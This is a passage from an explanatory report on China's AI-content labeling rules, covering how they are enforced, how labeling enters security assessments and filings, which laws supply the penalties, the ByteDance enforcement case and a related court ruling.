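On 12 February 2026 the CAC published a batch of cases against platforms that had carried AI-generated content without the required labels. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases* (2026) lists social media, online shopping, search and messaging among the activities involved. The regulator was therefore acting on missing labels within six months of the rules taking effect, but these selected cases do not establish how common the problem was.

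Figures for short videos followed on 10 July. Over nearly two months, major platforms removed more than 241,000 videos that broke the labeling requirements, acted against more than 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times, according to Yicai's *短视频内容标注不规范 一批账号和平台被处置* (2026). These totals cover all label categories. The examples the CAC published with them were staged dramas, such as one about a single father delivering takeaway meals with his child, and none involved AI.

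The largest figures come from a national campaign against AI misuse. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by 2 September 2026, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. These figures do not measure compliance with the labeling rules, because they could include correctly labeled items and probably leave out harmless unlabeled ones.

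Xinhua reported in February that leading social media platforms put visible notices on more than 220 million AI-generated items in the first four months. Dividing that number by the 150 billion items that generation services labeled in the same period would not give a compliance rate, because most chatbot answers never reach a social media platform. Calculating a compliance rate would require a sample of posts whose origin researchers already knew, and none of the official figures uses such a sample.

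### Do labels change what people believe?

A team at Xi'an Jiaotong University told Xinhua that users' skepticism toward unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the rules took effect. Xinhua's report does not explain how the team measured skepticism, how many people it studied or whether it had a comparison group. Even if the figure is right, labels may not have caused the increase, since people also saw far more AI-generated content during those months. More skepticism may not be an improvement if people also begin to doubt genuine videos.

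The same team said that investigators in one cross-border case traced responsibility for AI-generated fake news in 12 hours, compared with an average of 72 hours before. Implicit labels are meant to speed up tracing, but this is a single case, and the material must have kept enough information to be traced.

Research outside China has found that labels sometimes improve and sometimes harm engagement, trust and the recognition of misleading content, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own study examined the written policies of 40 social media platforms with English-language services, using 2,518 web pages collected between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly addressed AI-generated content. The study did not test whether platforms labeled individual posts correctly, and its data were collected before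 China's platform labeling rules took effect.

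## How labeling enters security assessment, filing and penalties

Chinese regulators also ask about labels before a service opens to the public. They do so through Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms if their generative AI services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in the English wording of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

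The labeling duty in Article 12 covers every provider that serves the public in mainland China, however small its influence, but only some of these providers need a security assessment under Article 17. The Interim Measures do not define which services need one, but a 2018 regulation on security assessments lists forums, blogs, chat groups, short video and livestreaming, along with any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can mobilize people. An image app with a public gallery easily fits that description. An app that only generates new backgrounds for passport photos may not, but its provider must still follow Article 12.

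### Two kinds of filing and a registration

Article 17 mentions only algorithm filing, which comes from a regulation on recommendation algorithms in force since March 2022. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, that regulation covers five types of algorithm, including those that generate or synthesize content. The Deep Synthesis Provisions extend the filing duty to technical supporters, so a company that only supplies the model behind someone else's app may have to file too.

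In practice, the CAC also runs a separate filing process for the generative AI service itself, based on the Interim Measures. Apps and functions that directly call a model another company has already filed go through a lighter procedure called registration. The CAC's local offices handle registrations, while the national CAC completes service filings.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings therefore rose by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, and registrations by slightly more, 520. The totals don't measure how many services operate without completing a procedure,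 or how many label their output correctly.

Apps and functions already online must display the name of the filed or registered model they use, with its filing or launch number, in a prominent place or on the product details page. This notice does not replace the label on each picture, and the metadata string has no field for the filing number.

### What the assessment checks

Article 12 of the Labeling Measures requires providers to supply "materials related to labeling" (AGORA's translation) when they file algorithms or undergo security assessments. The article does not list the materials.

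A more specific check appears in GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard on the safety of generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is meant to support filing, registration and testing, according to its introduction in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Clause 5.2(e) requires labels on generated content, such as images and videos, to comply with national regulations and standards documents. It sets no label format, so the details come from rules such as GB 45438-2025.

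Appendix B describes how to test labeling. The assessor first checks whether the provider's internal rules cover labeling, then whether the labels on generated content comply. Labeling belongs to a group of tests on model output, and a service must pass every test to pass the group, so a service with wrong labels would fail even if it had excellent scores for safe answers.

The other tests in the group are far more precise. To test whether output is safe, assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the model for manual review and at least 1,000 for automated review, and at least 90% of the answers must pass in each review. For labels, the appendix sets no sample size or pass rate, and it doesn't tell assessors to test whether metadata survives a download.

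The standard's reference list is also out of date, since it includes the 2023 practice guide but not GB 45438-2025. Clause 5.2(e) is worded generally enough to cover the newer standard, so a provider that used the guide's smaller notices would fail.

CSET doubts that authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid release of models in China. This doubt applies less to labeling, because providers have a duty to label even if they ignore the standard, which is only recommended.

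### What changed from the 2024 document

The 2025 standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 issued on 29 February 2024. Clause 7(d) of TC260-003 already required labels on images, video and other content to meet national rules and standards. That document listed labeling among the provider's general safety measures, whereas the 2025 standard lists it under model output. The 2024 document had detailed methods for testing training data, generated content and refusals, but none for labels.

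Under TC260-003, providers had to submit an assessment report when they filed, marking each clause as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable. A compliant result needed supporting evidence. Providers could carry out the assessment themselves or hire an outside body. If a provider did its own assessment, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts had to sign the report.

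Under these rules, a provider missing a required label could still continue the process by reporting that it had not yet met clause 7(d), describing the measures it had taken and giving a plan for meeting the requirement. The overall result would then be "partially compliant". TC260-003 did not specify whether the CAC would accept a filing with that result.

### One image generator from application to listing

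Suppose a company trains its own image model and wants to offer it through an app with a public gallery. The gallery lets users spread pictures to a wide audience, so the company treats the app as covered by Article 17.

For the security assessment, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering the standard's 31 types of risk. It also checks its labels. If the app puts a visible notice on all its 1024×1024-pixel pictures, the text must be at least 52 pixels high. The company confirms that each file contains the required metadata and that its internal rules explain who maintains the notice and the metadata.

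The company then files its algorithm and applies to its local CAC office to file the service, submitting its labeling materials with both applications. These could sensibly include sample pictures, a copy of the metadata string and the labeling section of the user agreement, though Article 12 of the Labeling Measures does not specifically require any of them. Once the national CAC completes the service filing, the company displays the model's name and filing number in the app.

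If the company had instead built the app on another firm's filed model, it could have registered with the local office. Registration would not have reduced its labeling duty, because a company that offers a service through someone else's model is still a provider.

Under Article 7 of the Labeling Measures, app stores must ask whether an app provides generative AI services and, if so, check its labeling materials. The Deep Synthesis Provisions separately require stores to check an app's security assessment and filing. According to AGORA's text, a store that finds a violation must respond with measures such as refusing to list the app, issuing a warning, suspending service or removing the app.

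Apple has added its own compliance page for apps distributed in mainland China. Developers have until 31 January 2027 to provide the information for existing apps covered by the requirements, but must include it when they submit new apps, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). The page covers chatbots, image and video generation, and voice or face editing. Developers who use another company's technology may also need to submit an authorization or usage agreement.

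Apple asks for a security assessment report from the National Internet Security Management Service Platform, according to its *App Store Connect Help*. Companies use that platform for assessments under the 2018 regulation, so the report may be separate from the one based on GB/T 45654-2025. TechNode does not mention labeling materials among the items Apple collects, and it is unclear how Apple carries out the check that Article 7 requires.

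Checking documents before listing cannot catch every problem. If the company later upgrades its model to produce pictures of 2048×2048 pixels, a notice still 52 pixels high would be too small, because the minimum would rise to 103. GB/T 45654-2025 calls for a new internal assessment after important model updates, which should catch the mistake. The CAC's September 2026 report on its campaign against AI misuse says Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also carried out spot checks on apps already in their stores.

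### Where the penalties come from

The Labeling Measures contain no penalties of their own. Article 13 requires the internet, telecommunications, public security and broadcasting regulators to handle violations under other laws and rules.

The legal rank of the Labeling Measures helps explain this. The page title of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that the agencies issued them by notice. They issued the Interim Measures by order, the usual form for a departmental rule. The Labeling Measures therefore appear to be a lower-ranking "normative document", and China's Administrative Penalty Law does not allow such documents to create penalties. Such documents can still explain what a higher-ranking rule requires, as the Labeling Measures' articles on explicit and implicit labels do for the Deep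 Synthesis Provisions.

Article 21 of the Interim Measures is the main source of penalties for providers. It first refers regulators to existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators may issue a warning, criticize the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Conduct that breaks other laws can also lead to police penalties or criminal liability. Article 21 itself sets no fine, because the agencies dropped the fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan included in the April 2023 draft.

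Article 21 applies only to providers. It does not cover a short-video platform that carries other people's clips but generates nothing itself, so a regulator would need another legal basis to punish the platform for missing notices. Similarly, Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions bans anyone, including users, from removing labels, but the general penalty clause in Article 22 names only service providers and technical supporters.

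The Cybersecurity Law may fill some of these gaps. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised fines for breaches of cybersecurity obligations and added an article on AI, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). The maximum fine is now 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), as Mondaq's *Data Newsletter* reports. The new AI article contains no labeling duty, so to fine a provider for a missing label, a regulator would have to link it to another obligation in the law. The size of the fine would depend on that obligation.

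Regulators began enforcing the labeling rules before these amendments took effect. On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and app-store removals for mobile apps with labeling failures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

### The ByteDance case

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action over three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying, whose international version is CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to AI characters; and Jimeng AI, the Chinese name for Dreamina. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that inspections had found that the products failed to label AI-generated content effectively.

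TechNode reported that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the Labeling Measures. The Labeling Measures describe the duty in detail, and the other two can support penalties. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the people responsible.

Chen and Cash reported for Reuters that the CAC gave no details of the penalties. It also did not disclose which articles the products violated, whether the missing labels were visible or hidden, or how much content was affected. The known measures against the companies are among the milder ones in Article 21, and no report mentions a fine or a suspension. Article 21's own list does not include penalties for individual employees, so those must have had some other basis, which the CAC did not identify.

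These omissions matter to other providers because Dreamina gives paying users files without a visible mark. The announcement does not show whether the CAC considers that practice incompatible with Article 9 of the Labeling Measures or instead found missing metadata or notices that were too small. Many services may have to change their subscriptions in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

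### A missing label as evidence of negligence

Companies can also face private lawsuits. In the 2024 Ultraman case, the Guangzhou Internet Court treated the missing label as part of the provider's failure to take reasonable care. The court also faulted the service for having no proper complaint channel and for not warning users against infringing other people's rights.

The court reasoned that a label protects copyright holders as well as the public's right to know. A copyright holder who can see that a picture came from an AI service can direct a complaint more effectively. The court found infringement because the pictures reproduced and adapted a protected character, so a label would not have made the copying lawful. The missing label helped establish that the provider was at fault and owed damages. The court awarded 10,000 yuan of the 300,000 claimed.

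The ruling does not establish that a missing label alone is enough for liability. The court considered three failures together, and the owner had a separate copyright claim. Chinese courts are also not bound by such a ruling the way common-law courts are bound by precedent.

### Fraud prevention and control of content

Regulators present labeling as protection against deception. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) describes the ByteDance action as part of an effort to curb misinformation and cites official concern that fabricated images, videos and voices could increase fraud. People in China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before, according to the same report.

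Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argued in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that information control is a central goal of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, though he also found much else of interest in them.

The assessment and filing system substantially supports this criticism, because the procedure that reviews labeling materials examines political content much more closely. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". In GB/T 45654-2025, the first category of risk includes inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity, alongside terrorism, violence and pornography. The test bank needs at least 50 questions on each risk in that category, whereas the label check has no minimum.

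Visible labels fit the regulators' stated aim better, because providers must add them only where content may mislead the public. They would help someone who sees a fake disaster scene or hears a cloned celebrity voice. They do little to suppress an opinion, since people can still read a criticism of the government when it is labeled.

The content number in an implicit label can help investigators trace a fraudulent video, or a piece of political satire, to the service that made it. The provider may then be able to match the number to an account, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions require it to verify users' real identities. Article 12 of the Labeling Measures also directs providers to share label information to combat illegal activity, which in China includes some political speech. The metadata string has no field for the user's name, so tracing a person still requires the provider's records.

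The rules require implicit labels on all output, including content that could not mislead anyone. This is the strongest textual evidence of a purpose beyond fraud prevention, but the requirement is also consistent with fraud prevention alone, because a provider cannot predict how someone will use a picture.

The CAC's 2026 campaign also combined both purposes. The cases it published included fake disaster footage, face-swapped public figures, digital humans used to mislead older shoppers, and accounts that used AI to rewrite *Journey to the West* and other classics in ways that contradicted the main characters' established images. The CAC reported in the same document that chatbot companies had strengthened their labeling. It did not report whether the rewritten classics were labeled, but the labeling rules would not have protected them from removal even if they were.
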